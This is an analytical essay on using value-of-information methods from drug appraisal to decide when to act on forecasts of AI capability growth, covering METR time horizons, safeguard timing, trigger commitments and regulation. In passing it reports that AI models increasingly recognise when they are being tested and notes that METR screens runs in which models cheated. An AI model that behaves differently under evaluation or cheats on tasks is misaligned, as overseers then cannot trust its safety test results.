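The weights in the rising-hazard example are hard to defend. Log-normal and log-logistic curves can't have a hazard that rises throughout, but together they got 48% of the weight for the new treatment. Vervaart and colleagues point this out, and warn against relying on AIC alone when data are immature. The weights affected the forecast considerably. The averaged estimate of mean survival was 73 months, but the Weibull and gamma distributions that generated the new-treatment data both have means below 70.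 An analyst with good reason to expect a rising hazard should exclude the two unsuitable curves before calculating the value of more data.

Step 1 also treats each curve's AIC weight as the probability that the curve will generate the future data, which AIC weights weren't designed to measure. They are higher for curves that are likely to predict well.

Every simulated future therefore comes from one of the candidate curves. This makes the EVSI too low, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that new data will show all the candidates to be wrong, which could be the most useful thing for a decision maker to learn.

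The calculation can also overstate the value of a longer follow-up. In the simulation, one of the analyst's candidate curves always produced the data, so more data bring the forecast closer to the truth on average. Real data can mislead an analyst whose candidate curves are all wrong. In one of the simulated trials that Rutherford and colleagues ran, two more years of follow-up made a spline's long-term forecast worse. EVSI can never be negative, so it can't show when more data would make a forecast worse. The omissions can make the total too high or too low, depending on the application.

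### Uncertainty about the years after the trial

Vervaart and colleagues also assume that a curve's parameters stay the same after the observed period, so each new month of data directly informs the estimate of survival 20 years later. *The Impact of Alternative Specifications of Uncertainty Relating to Extrapolation* (Coyle and Coyle, 2025) examines how the value of information changes without this assumption.

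Their example is a hypothetical drug that halves the rate at which patients progress from moderate to severe disease in a one-year trial. The first version of their model used a single uncertain number for the drug's effect in every year. The other versions used a separate number for the effect in later years, with varying degrees of correlation to the effect in the trial year. The table shows the value of learning each number exactly, in Canadian dollars per patient. In the last three rows, the variance of the later effect grows by 10% a year, which is the version Coyle and Coyle recommend.

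| Assumption about the drug's effect | Learning the effect in the trial year | Learning the effect in later years |
|---|---|---|
| One number for all years | $2,738 | Same number |
| Separate numbers, correlation 0 | $44 | $3,127 |
| Separate numbers, correlation 0.2 | $382 | $3,337 |
| Separate numbers, correlation 0.6 | $2,017 | $3,726 |

The other rows show that most of the value in the first row, which seems to justify repeating the one-year trial, comes from assuming that the drug's effect in the first year reveals its effect in all later years. If the two are unrelated, even perfect knowledge of the first year's effect is worth almost nothing, because one year is a small part of a patient's remaining life. Studying the later years directly would be better.

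Coyle and Coyle acknowledge that analysts have to choose the correlation and the variance by judgement. Their result still gives a reason to doubt the four-curve example's estimate that one more year captures 73% of the value of perfect information. If the hazard can change after the trial in ways that the first two years don't reveal, perfect information is worth more and the extra year captures a smaller share of it.

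For an AI trend, measuring existing AI models more precisely, perhaps by giving them more tasks, is the equivalent of repeating the short trial. If the growth rate never changed, more precise measurements would improve forecasts however far ahead they look. If the growth rate drifts or changes suddenly, an accurate estimate of the past rate helps mainly with the near future, and the forecaster has to wait for new releases to learn about later growth.

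### What to replace for an AI trend

Vervaart and colleagues note that their method applies to any decision for which an analyst can assign probability weights to competing scenarios. An AI forecaster could therefore keep the six steps and the regression shortcut, but would have to replace nearly all of their inputs.

| In the medical calculation | For an AI trend |
|---|---|
| New treatment or standard care | The actions available, such as starting a safeguard now or not building one |
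| Net benefit in months of life | The gain or loss from each action at each level of capability |
| Survival curves | Growth curves, with allowances for trend breaks and discrepancy |
| Patients still alive in the trial | AI models that developers will release and METR will measure |
| Time of death, or censoring | Measured time horizon with its error, or "above the task ceiling" |
| Deaths and time at risk | Perhaps the highest new time horizon and the slope across new releases |
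| Future patients | The people whose decisions will depend on the forecast |
| Cost of continuing the trial | Cost of the evaluations and of any delay |

The second row is probably the hardest. In the invented trials, mean survival was the benefit, so each curve gave the value of a treatment directly. A time horizon has no such value until someone specifies what they would do in response to it and what the consequences would be.

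In the safeguard example from the section on weighting, a company starts building if the chance of a 125-year time horizon by the end of 2030 is above 25%. That rule makes sense, for instance, for a safeguard that costs $1 million and would prevent a $4 million loss if the time horizon reached 125 years by then. With equal weights on the three trends, the chance is 29%, so the company builds the safeguard.

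If the company knew which curve was right, it would build only under the quadratic, where the chance is 87%. Its average cost, including the 1% risk it would accept under the linear trend, would be about $350,000, so knowing the curve is worth about $650,000. Perfect information about whether AI will cross the threshold is worth slightly more, about $710,000, and a year of new measurements can't be worth more than that to this company. Almost all of the value of perfect information comes from uncertainty about the curve, so a company that used only the best-fitting curve would miss most of that value.

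Simulating the data is also harder than in a trial. Vervaart and colleagues knew how many patients were still alive, but a forecaster doesn't know how many AI models developers will release next year or which ones METR will have time to measure, so the simulation has to include both uncertainties. It should also give related releases correlated errors, because treating the errors as independent would make waiting look too valuable.

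The two-number summary needs testing because deaths and time at risk have no direct equivalent in AI capabilities data. The highest new time horizon and the slope might work, but a forecaster who cares about acceleration may need a third number for how much the growth curve bends. If the summary leaves out something the decision depends on, the regression can't recover it, and the EVSI estimate will be too low. The forecaster can check for this by running the slow method for one length of follow-up and comparing the two estimates.

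Finally, the method calculates the value of looking at the data once, on a fixed date. New AI results arrive every few weeks, and a company could reconsider after each one. Finding the best policy for a series of looks is much harder, because the value of waiting now depends on every choice the company might make later. A simpler approach is to recalculate after each major release whether it is worth waiting for the next, much as researchers do at each interim analysis in the adaptive trial design.

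## How soon new AI results can tell two growth curves apart

A company that recalculates after each release whether to wait for the next one needs to know how quickly new results will favor one growth curve over another. When the curves separate gradually, early results do little to distinguish them, but the evidence then builds up quickly.

In an invented example, the best AI models today have a time horizon of 40 hours. After *t* months, steady growth adds *t*/4 doublings, or one every four months, while fast growth adds *t*/4 + 0.0052*t*² doublings. Both curves grow at the same rate today, but by month 26 the fast one is growing twice as quickly. A developer sets a new record every two months (Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to Cotra), and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The company considers the two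 curves equally likely.

| Month | Steady growth | Fast growth | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 113 hours | 129 hours | 0.19 |
| 8 | 160 hours | 202 hours | 0.33 |
| 12 | 320 hours | 538 hours | 0.75 |
| 18 | 905 hours | 2,900 hours | 1.7 |
| 26 | 3,600 hours | 41,000 hours | 3.5 |

For the first eight months, the gap is smaller than the error in a single measurement.

### The separation formula

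Evidence between two curves is easiest to add up as a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under one curve than under the other. With normal errors of standard deviation σ, a measurement *y* contributes

[(*y* − steady)² − (*y* − fast)²] / (2σ²)

in favor of fast growth. Suppose growth really is fast, so that *y* is the fast curve plus an error *e*. If the gap between the curves is *d*, the top line becomes (*d* + *e*)² − *e*², or *d*² + 2*de*. The errors average zero, so the measurement contributes *d*²/(2σ²) on average. If growth is steady, it contributes the same amount in the other direction. Over all the measurements up to month *t*, the expected log-likelihood ratio in favor of the true curve is

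*R* = Σ *d*ᵢ² / (2σ²)

In the example, *d* is 0.0052*t*² and σ is 0.5, so *R* is 0.000054 times the sum of *t*⁴ over months 2, 4, 6 and so on. The third column below converts *R* into the probability the company would give the true curve after a typical set of results. The last column is the chance that the evidence favors the wrong curve.

| Month | *R* | Typical probability of the true curve | Chance of favoring the wrong curve |
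|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.08 | 52% | 42% |
| 8 | 0.31 | 58% | 35% |
| 12 | 2.0 | 88% | 16% |
| 18 | 13 | Above 99.9% | 0.5% |

The evidence *R* grows with roughly the fifth power of time. The gap between the curves grows with the square of time, so the squared gap grows with the fourth power. Summing over measurements adds another power because their number also grows with time. Doubling a long wait therefore multiplies *R* by about 32. Going from 6 months to 12 multiplies it by 23, because the fifth-power rule is less accurate with so few measurements.

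The latest measurements supply most of the evidence. Of the six made by month 12, the last accounts for 57% of *R*. METR skips some releases, and without that last measurement *R* would be 0.85 instead of 2.0.

A sudden change in pace would be much easier to detect than a gradual acceleration, because most of the extra growth in a gradual acceleration comes late. If growth switched today to one doubling every 2.6 months, the time horizon would reach the same level at month 26 as on the fast curve. But the gap would open in proportion to time, and *R* would grow with roughly the cube of time. *R* would reach 2.0 after 6 months and 13 after 12.

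### What the evidence is worth to a decision

Suppose the company can build a safeguard. If growth is fast and the safeguard isn't ready in time, the company loses 10 units. If growth is steady, starting now loses 3 units, because the company could have built something cheaper and better suited later. The other two outcomes add no loss.

If the two curves are equally likely, the company loses 1.5 units on average by starting the safeguard and 5 by not starting, so if it has to decide today, it should start. If it knew which curve was right, it would lose nothing, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 1.5 units. Not starting is the better choice only if the probability of fast growth is below 3/13, or about 23%.

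The log-likelihood ratio is normally distributed with a mean of *R* in favor of the true curve and a variance of 2*R*. That gives the value of waiting for the data and then deciding (the EVSI) directly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.2 is the logarithm of 10/3:

EVSI = 1.5 × Φ((*R* − 1.2)/√(2*R*)) − 5 × Φ(−(*R* + 1.2)/√(2*R*))

The first term is the saving when growth is steady and the company drops the safeguard because of the data. The second is the loss when growth is fast and the company drops the safeguard because of misleading data.

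| Months of waiting | Chance that the data change the decision | EVSI | Share of EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.00 | Less than 0.1% |
| 8 | 8% | 0.05 | 4% |
| 12 | 35% | 0.70 | 47% |
| 18 | 50% | 1.47 | 98% |

In the simulated trial of Vervaart and colleagues, the first extra year of follow-up was worth the most. In the AI example, the first six months are worth almost nothing, and months 12 to 18 are worth slightly more than the entire first year. The trial followed hundreds of patients, and its curves already implied different death rates for the next month. The AI example has one measurement every two months, and its two curves start with the same slope.

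The costs also explain part of the slow start. The company initially favors starting strongly enough that weak evidence can't change its decision. If starting unnecessarily cost 10 units instead of 3, the company would be undecided today, and even weak evidence would be useful. Six months of results would then provide 16% of the value of perfect information. Early AI results are therefore worth more to someone close to indifferent, though they are no better at identifying the curve.

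### When the safeguard takes too long to build

The EVSI figures assume that the company can still act once the data arrive. Suppose AI becomes dangerous without the safeguard at 10 doublings above today's level, a time horizon of about 41,000 hours, or 20 working years. Fast growth reaches that level at month 26 and steady growth at month 40. To be safe under fast growth, the company has to start building the safeguard early enough to finish by month 26.

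| Time to build | Latest safe start | EVSI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Month 8 | 0.05 |
| 14 months | Month 12 | 0.70 |
| 12 months | Month 14 | 1.10 |
| 10 months | Month 16 | 1.36 |
| 6 months | Month 20 | 1.50 |

If the safeguard takes 18 months to build, the company has to commit before the data can help, but if it takes 6 months, the company can wait until month 20 and get nearly all the value of perfect information. Shortening the build from 18 months to 12 makes the same evidence about 20 times as valuable.

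Publication delays make the 18-month case worse. METR runs each AI model six times on every task, then checks for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of its token budget. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, so the result for a model released in month 8 would arrive after the deadline. The company would have only the measurements up to month 6, and their value rounds to 0.00.

Doubling the bend (to 0.0104*t*²) would make the evidence at any given date four times as strong, but it would also leave less time to collect it. Fast growth would then reach the danger level at about month 21, so the company would have to start an 18-month safeguard around month 3, after a single measurement.

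### Refitting the steady curve

The example so far assumes that the company knows exactly where steady growth would lead. Real forecasters have to estimate the steady curve from data, so its slope is uncertain too. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's linear trend has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Over a year, the two ends of that interval lead to forecasts 0.9 doublings apart, which is more than the 0.75 doublings between steady and fast growth in the example.

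A forecaster who sees slightly high results can therefore explain them with a slightly steeper straight line. Each refit tilts the line upwards, so it matches part of the bend. The formula for *R* still works, but *d* becomes the part of the gap that no straight line can reproduce.

How much is left depends on the earlier data. In the third column below, the forecaster also has 12 equally precise measurements from the past two years, when growth was steady. In the last column, the forecaster distrusts the older data and fits the line only to the new results.

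| Month | *R*, steady curve known | *R*, line refitted to old and new results | *R*, line refitted to new results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 18 | 13 | 3.9 | 0.27 |

With the older record, refitting cuts the EVSI from 0.70 to 0.27 at month 12 and from 1.47 to 1.08 at month 18. Without the older record, even 18 months of results hardly distinguish the curves. A forecaster who chooses a short observation window because growth has changed therefore also discards much of the baseline needed to detect another change.

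Estimates of a speed-up are still imprecise after about a year of data. Mowshowitz gives METR's range for Anthropic's recent speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The fast curve in the example averages only 1.25 times the steady pace over its first year.

### How forecast errors grow

The example also assumes that progress lies exactly on one of the curves and that only the measurements are noisy. But a real surprise, such as a new training method, can shift all later values. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models such surprises using a random walk with drift. In each period, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the next period starts where the last one ended.

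Their forecast takes the average change over the last *m* periods and extends it τ periods from the latest value. If *k* is the standard deviation of the shocks, estimated from the same record, the expected squared error is given by

E[(error/*k*)²] = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate however long the record is. The τ²/*m* comes from error in the estimated growth rate. That estimate has variance *k*²/*m*, and the forecast multiplies its error by τ. The fraction in front accounts for having estimated *k* as well, and is close to 1 unless the record is short.

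In the table, each period is two months and *k* is 0.3 doublings. The entries are typical errors in doublings.

| Past changes in the record | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 26 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (10 months) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 12 (2 years) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 24 (4 years) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

A longer record helps most with distant forecasts. A forecaster with two years of data is typically off by 1.0 doublings when predicting 12 months ahead, which is already more than the 0.75-doubling gap between steady and fast growth.

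Farmer and Lafond backtested the approach on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals, usually fitting only the five most recent yearly changes. Once they allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next period, forecast errors grew with the time horizon much as the theory predicts. If half of each shock carries over, the 26-month forecast error with two years of data rises from 1.7 doublings to 2.3.

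Their sample probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the full record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known. They also found that faster-improving technologies improved more erratically. Extending their two fitted relationships to growth of three doublings a year gives yearly shocks of about 1.2 or 2.3 doublings, compared with 0.7 in the table. That is a long extrapolation, since the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved by about 1.2 doublings a year. The time horizon's annual growth since 2024 has varied by less than either estimated shock, but that record covers only three years.

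Lasting shocks also make the two curves take longer to tell apart. Suppose the company measures every record perfectly, but each two-month step has a shock of 0.3 doublings. Then only the changes between records are informative, and *R* grows with roughly the cube of time instead of the fifth power. It reaches 0.69 at month 12 and 3.2 at month 20. The EVSI at month 20 is 0.97 instead of 1.50, so even the company with a 6-month safeguard would have to decide with considerable doubt.

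### Better measurement or a longer wait

A company that can't wait might pay for more precise measurements instead. Because *R* depends on the square of the error, halving the error quadruples the evidence. The table shows the EVSI in the original example, with a known steady curve and no lasting shocks.

| Decision at month | Error of 0.25 doublings | Error of 0.5 doublings | Error of 1 doubling |
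|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 1.37 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.24 |

An error of one doubling at month 16 gives almost the same value as an error of half a doubling at month 12. Halving the error at month 12 therefore helps about as much as waiting four more months. In general, halving the error has the same effect as waiting about a third longer, because 1.32⁵ is about 4. Better measurement matters most when a deadline rules out waiting longer.

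It's unclear which column describes METR's data. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, which suggests the last column. But in a reply to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR researcher LawrenceC points out that the intervals largely reflect uncertainty about the task suite. Every AI model takes the same tasks, so some of that error shifts all the time horizons together and cancels out when a forecaster estimates growth.

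Revising a task suite affects models differently, so the effects don't fully cancel when models are compared. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, changing the ratio between them by half a doubling. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The old and new suites shared many tasks, and a completely new set could have changed the estimates more. Changing suites halfway through the wait could therefore create or hide much of the gap the company is looking for.

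### What new long tasks would cost

The precision of a time horizon estimate depends on having enough tasks near that horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks in METR's suite that were shorter than four minutes. Those results give almost no information about whether its time horizon is 12 hours or 24. The post urges METR to add tasks lasting from 16 hours to 5 days.

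METR's formula gives a rough estimate of how many tasks a suite would need. With Opus 4.6's slope (β of about 0.6), *N* independent tasks near the time horizon give a standard error of about 4.8/√*N* doublings. The 19 tasks longer than eight hours would give a standard error of 1.1 doublings, close to the 0.9 implied by METR's interval. The next table estimates the cost of a suite for month 12 of the example, when the time horizon under steady growth has reached 320 hours. It assumes that two people complete each task and that their time costs $100 an hour.

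| Target error | Tasks needed | Hours of expert time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 23 | 15,000 | $1.5 million |
| 0.5 doublings | 93 | 60,000 | $6 million |
| 0.25 doublings | 370 | 237,000 | $24 million |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, and each doubling of the time horizon doubles the cost of timing people on each task. Failed attempts would add to that cost. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically made about four attempts at each existing task. Running the AI models more often on the same tasks would be cheaper but help less, since a model usually gets the same result on a given task every time.

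At month 12, reducing the error from one doubling to half a doubling adds 0.56 units of value and costs $4.5 million more. This is justified for the company alone if a unit is worth more than about $8 million, which means being caught without the safeguard would cost over $80 million. Many organizations could use the same measurements, which strengthens the case for paying for them jointly. But if the deadline allows, waiting until month 16 has nearly the same value and needs no extra tasks.

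Money can't remove all of the delay, because a person needs eight weeks to finish a 320-hour task. One person who replied to the post says that timing METR's earlier tasks took several researcher-years, and expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially. According to LawrenceC, MirrorCode, a task suite METR built with Epoch AI, turned out to be less representative than the existing tasks, and AI models seem to have partly saturated it before it was finished.

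METR could save money by estimating task lengths instead of timing people, as it already does for most long tasks. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around time horizons by only 14%. If that holds for long tasks, a large suite with estimated lengths would be more informative than a small one with careful timings. It may not hold, because estimates for the longest tasks can be wrong in the same direction, and adding tasks doesn't average that out.

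The reply about researcher-years also mentions training AI systems to judge task difficulty and switching to measures other than human hours. It suggests that in 2027 METR might be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a time horizon is above 200 hours. In the example, fast growth passes 200 hours at month 8 and steady growth at month 10. If METR could report only "more than 200 hours" once the horizon passed that level, later results would fit both curves about equally well. However long the company waited, *R* would stay below half the value it otherwise reaches at month 12.

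## Deciding whether to wait, act now, or act while observing

A company that knows what more data would be worth and how soon it could arrive still has to decide what to do. It can wait, act now, or take part of the action now and leave the rest until later. Health bodies face the same choice with new drugs, and economists have worked out in some detail when each option is best.

### Approving a drug while the evidence is incomplete

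*Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) describes four recommendations that NICE can make. NICE can approve a drug or reject it. It can recommend the drug "only in research", which means the NHS pays for it only for patients in a suitable study. It can also give "approval with research", which means every eligible patient gets the drug while a study continues.

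In the earlier example, a drug gives each patient 6 months of healthy life if one curve is right and takes away 2 months if the other is, and the two curves are equally likely. Suppose 1,000 patients a year need treatment for ten years, and a three-year study would show for certain which curve is right. The table gives the expected gain in months of healthy life, excluding patients in the study.

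| Recommendation | First three years | Next seven years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, no study | 6,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Only in research | 0 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Approval with research, drug withdrawn after a bad result | 6,000 | 21,000 | 27,000 |
| Approval with research, drug never withdrawn | 6,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |

Approval with research is easily the best option if the study goes ahead and NICE acts on a bad result, but often the study won't go ahead. Once everyone can have a drug, doctors are unlikely to think it ethical to randomly assign some patients to go without it, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for a trial that might reduce its sales. If approval rules out the study, NICE does slightly better to withhold the drug, even if it expects the drug to be worth its cost.

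The other weak point is whether NICE would withdraw the drug after a bad result. If the probability that it would is *q*, approval with research is worth 20,000 + 7,000*q* months, which beats "only in research" when *q* is above one in seven. That threshold is low, but Claxton and colleagues thought in 2011 that NICE had no credible way to punish a manufacturer for skipping a promised study. Without the study, NICE would have the same evidence at the review as when it approved the drug, so it could hardly justify refusing new patients what it had given earlier ones.

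Costs that the NHS can't recover also favor waiting. Suppose introducing the drug requires equipment and training worth 12,000 months of healthy life. Under approval with research, the NHS is certain to spend this. Under "only in research", it spends this only if the study goes well, which happens half the time. Both options are then worth 15,000 months, and at any higher cost it is better to wait. Claxton and colleagues cite a machine for treating chronic angina as an example. Patients with a stable condition can start treatment later and still benefit, so delay harms them less than it would harm patients with a fast-moving cancer, some of whom would die before the study's results came out.

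### How much the Cancer Drugs Fund resolves

The Cancer Drugs Fund, in its present form since 2016, gives drugs time-limited approval with research. Patients get the drug for a set period, and NICE then appraises it again from scratch, as the health minister Merron (2026) explained to Parliament in *Cancer*.

Drugs that enter the fund usually stay on the NHS. *Bridging the Uncertainty* reviewed 24 drugs that NICE reappraised between February 2022 and March 2025. NICE recommended 23 of them, five for a narrower group of patients than before. The median time from entering the fund to routine funding was 43.6 months, and the process often took longer than planned. We can't tell from the 96% success rate alone whether NICE picked good drugs, companies cut their prices, or NICE finds it hard to remove a drug that people are already using.

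The data often didn't settle the original questions. Okediji, Austin and colleagues (2026), in *Does participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund resolve uncertainty*, took 12 drugs at random and found 30 uncertainties that NICE had named when the drugs entered the fund. By the reappraisal, the evidence had resolved 37% of them, partly resolved 17% and left 47% open. These are preliminary figures from NICE's own staff, who have not yet examined how much the open questions mattered to the decisions.

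Tecartus, a treatment for mantle cell lymphoma made from the patient's own immune cells, shows how a question can stay open for years. It has a list price of £316,118 and has been available through the fund since 2021. Merron puts the number of patients at 202. By the reappraisal, the main trial had followed patients for a median of 67.8 months, and their median survival was 46.5 months. But NICE's *Brexucabtagene autoleucel for treating relapsed or refractory mantle cell lymphoma* (2025) still lists as unknown whether the treatment can cure the cancer and how long people live after it.

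Everyone in that trial had received Tecartus. The best figures for the alternative, a chemotherapy combination, came from a separate group of 36 patients with a median survival of 12.5 months, and nobody knew how comparable the two groups were. More years of follow-up could not provide the missing comparison. NHS records did show that its patients were older on average than those in the trial (66 against 63), which affected the estimate of value for money. But NICE's HTA Lab, which works on appraisal methods, found that such records rarely lead to changes in the economic model at reappraisal, even when they could.

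In December 2025, NICE's final draft guidance recommended against Tecartus but allowed patients who had already started treatment to continue. Three charities appealed, and according to Anthony Nolan's *Charities and patients welcome NICE decision* (2026), NICE agreed in June to reconsider. Access can therefore be hard to end even when everyone is told from the start that it is temporary.

### Holding back, monitoring and starting early

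AI developers and governments have rough equivalents of each medical option.

| Medical option | AI equivalent | What the decision maker can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Only in research | Hold back a release and give access only to selected testers | Nearly everything |
| Approval with research | Release the AI model through a monitored service | Future access, but not harm already done |
| Approval with large irrecoverable costs | Publish the AI model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) | Nothing |
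| No close equivalent | Start building a slow safeguard | Spending that hasn't happened yet |

Publishing a model's weights calls for the most caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can't recall them, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies. A developer that is unsure about a model could run it as a monitored service first and publish the weights later.

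The choice between the two medical options depends heavily on whether approval would stop the research. Acting on a forecast of AI capabilities mostly avoids this problem, because developers will release AI models and METR will measure them whether or not a particular company builds its safeguard. The company is therefore deciding only when to act. Vervaart and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, in which the manufacturer has already committed to continuing a trial. A health body can then gain by postponing its decision even if it cannot order research.

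There are two exceptions. A government that halts AI development would change the trend it is watching. And some facts about an AI model, such as how criminals try to use it, can be learned only when people have access to it, so a company that holds back a release will learn about the general trend but not about those facts.

Continuing to observe also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. METR measures how AI performs on work with checkable answers, so a company that needs to know how it performs on its own messier projects could wait for years and still not find out, as happened to NICE with Tecartus. The company would do better to start recording results on its own projects now.

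When a safeguard takes a long time to build, the company can often split the work into stages. In the previous section's example, an 18-month build had to start by month 8, when the new data were worth only 0.05 units. Suppose the first four months are design work, which accounts for 0.5 of the 3 units that an unnecessary safeguard would lose. The company can finish the design work by month 12 and then decide whether to build. The data it has by then are worth about 0.54 units, roughly ten times as much, even after allowing for the design work it might waste. This works only if the early stage accounts for a small part of the potential loss and shortens the remaining work.

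### The case for delay and the case against it

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Published evidence about capabilities also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work from before December 2025, reported that AI agents could reliably complete tasks of about half an hour. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues) cited 70 minutes at an 80% success rate.

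A government can ease the dilemma with modest measures that also produce evidence. A rule that developers must report serious incidents is easy to repeal, and the government learns something whether or not incidents are reported. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting on how far AI is automating AI research, including how companies divide their computing power and how often they let AI make high-stakes decisions. But these measures can't prevent the harm they record, so the dilemma remains. Waiting may not bring clearer evidence either. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a reassuring test result next year may be weaker evidence of safety than one today.

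The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman made a formal case for slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology speeds up growth but might also cause a disaster, and society learns about the risk over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Without regulation, companies adopt too fast because other people bear part of the damage.

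Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied that this depends on how society learns. If people discover an AI system's harms mainly by using it, delaying adoption postpones both the discovery and the benefits. He concluded that learning by use generally favors faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

In an invented example, a technology has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is safe, using it everywhere is worth 1 unit in the first year and 10 units over all later years. If it is harmful, using it everywhere does 20 units of lasting damage before anyone can stop it. We assume that a trial in a tenth of its uses would do a tenth of the damage and still reveal the problem.

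| Policy | Expected value if the harm becomes known with time | Expected value if only use reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Use it in a tenth of cases first | 8.9 | 8.9 |

Waiting is the best policy in one column and the worst in the other. Limited use is almost as good as waiting in the first case and clearly the best policy in the second, so someone who doesn't know which column applies should start small. Starting small fails when the harm is too rare to show up in a tenth of uses, or when the release can't be kept small, as with published weights.

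A third argument concerns rules rather than adoption. A government that writes a rule before it understands the technology may be stuck with its mistakes. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push decision makers into restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Suppose, for example, that a legislature had decided in January 2026 to require safeguards once an AI model's time horizon passed 40 hours on METR's tasks. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the threshold would have depended on a number that nobody could measure properly. By November, METR had replaced the tasks.

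Legislators can reduce this risk by giving a rule an expiry date, or by letting a regulator update the rule's test but not its purpose. They should also consider which mistakes would become permanent if they did nothing. Patients and charities organized around Tecartus once it was available, and businesses will do the same around AI products. A government that delays a rule until the evidence is clear may then find it harder to pass.

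### Commitments that name a trigger

A decision maker who wants neither to act now nor to wait indefinitely can announce in advance which result will lead to which action. Bengio and colleagues describe a typical "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises to strengthen its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if tests find that an AI model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of those frameworks are built around if-then commitments.

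The consequences vary. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI required safeguards for AI models it rated "High" and promised to halt development of "Critical" ones until its safeguards met a set standard. Meta would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical one. Magic, a smaller developer, set numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks. Reaching one would lead to tests for dangerous capabilities, and then to either safeguards or a halt.

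A trigger for action can require proof of danger or only a failure to rule it out. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. With time horizons, the two standards can give opposite answers. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the top of the interval was 66 hours. A 40-hour trigger would have applied if it used the top of the interval, but not if it used the central estimate. A forecaster who has averaged several curves can use either standard, so a commitment to act should state which one applies.

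Developers also have to decide how often to test. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after at most six months of accumulated improvements, while Google DeepMind aimed for three months in its first framework. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months and 1.8 in three.

A trigger therefore has to be well below the dangerous level. Suppose a developer tests every six months, takes two weeks to analyze the results, and then needs four months to put safeguards in place. If AI models cross the trigger just after one test, the developer might not notice until the next, so it has to allow for 10.5 months of growth, or 2.9 doublings. If the danger begins at a time horizon of 320 hours, the trigger should be about 42 hours. Testing every three months would allow a trigger of about 75 hours. Measurement error and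 any speed-up in growth are reasons to set the trigger even lower.

Nothing in such a commitment forces a developer to keep it. Bengio and colleagues report that developers kept an earlier set of voluntary commitments unevenly. Outside checks on the newer frameworks are still limited, with no standard audits. The frameworks also rarely set numerical limits on risk itself, as aviation and nuclear power do. A developer whose tests cross a threshold is in much the same position as NICE when a manufacturer has skipped its study. The developer has said what should happen but will have strong reasons not to do it, since delaying a release loses customers to competitors. California and the European Union have begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements, mainly on transparency, but it is too early to know their effect.

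A trigger based on one measure can also miss important changes. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research and recommend reading them together. If companies let AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the combination is worrying even if neither change would be on its own.

### Fixing the rule before the data arrive

A company that checks each new result and acts whenever one looks striking will act on too many false alarms. Suppose growth is steady and the company runs a standard statistical test for acceleration at the 5% significance level. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the company tests after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. For this reason, medical researchers who analyze a trial before it ends set stricter thresholds in advance.

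Bayesian updating avoids this problem because the probability at month 8 doesn't depend on how often the company looked beforehand. But the company can still change the inputs. In the earlier example, equal weights favored building the safeguard, but AIC weights did not. A manager who doesn't want to pay for the safeguard could choose AIC weights after seeing both results and give a reasonable defense of the choice. The manager could also drop a curve, start the observation window a year later, or decide that the newest measurement was unreliable.

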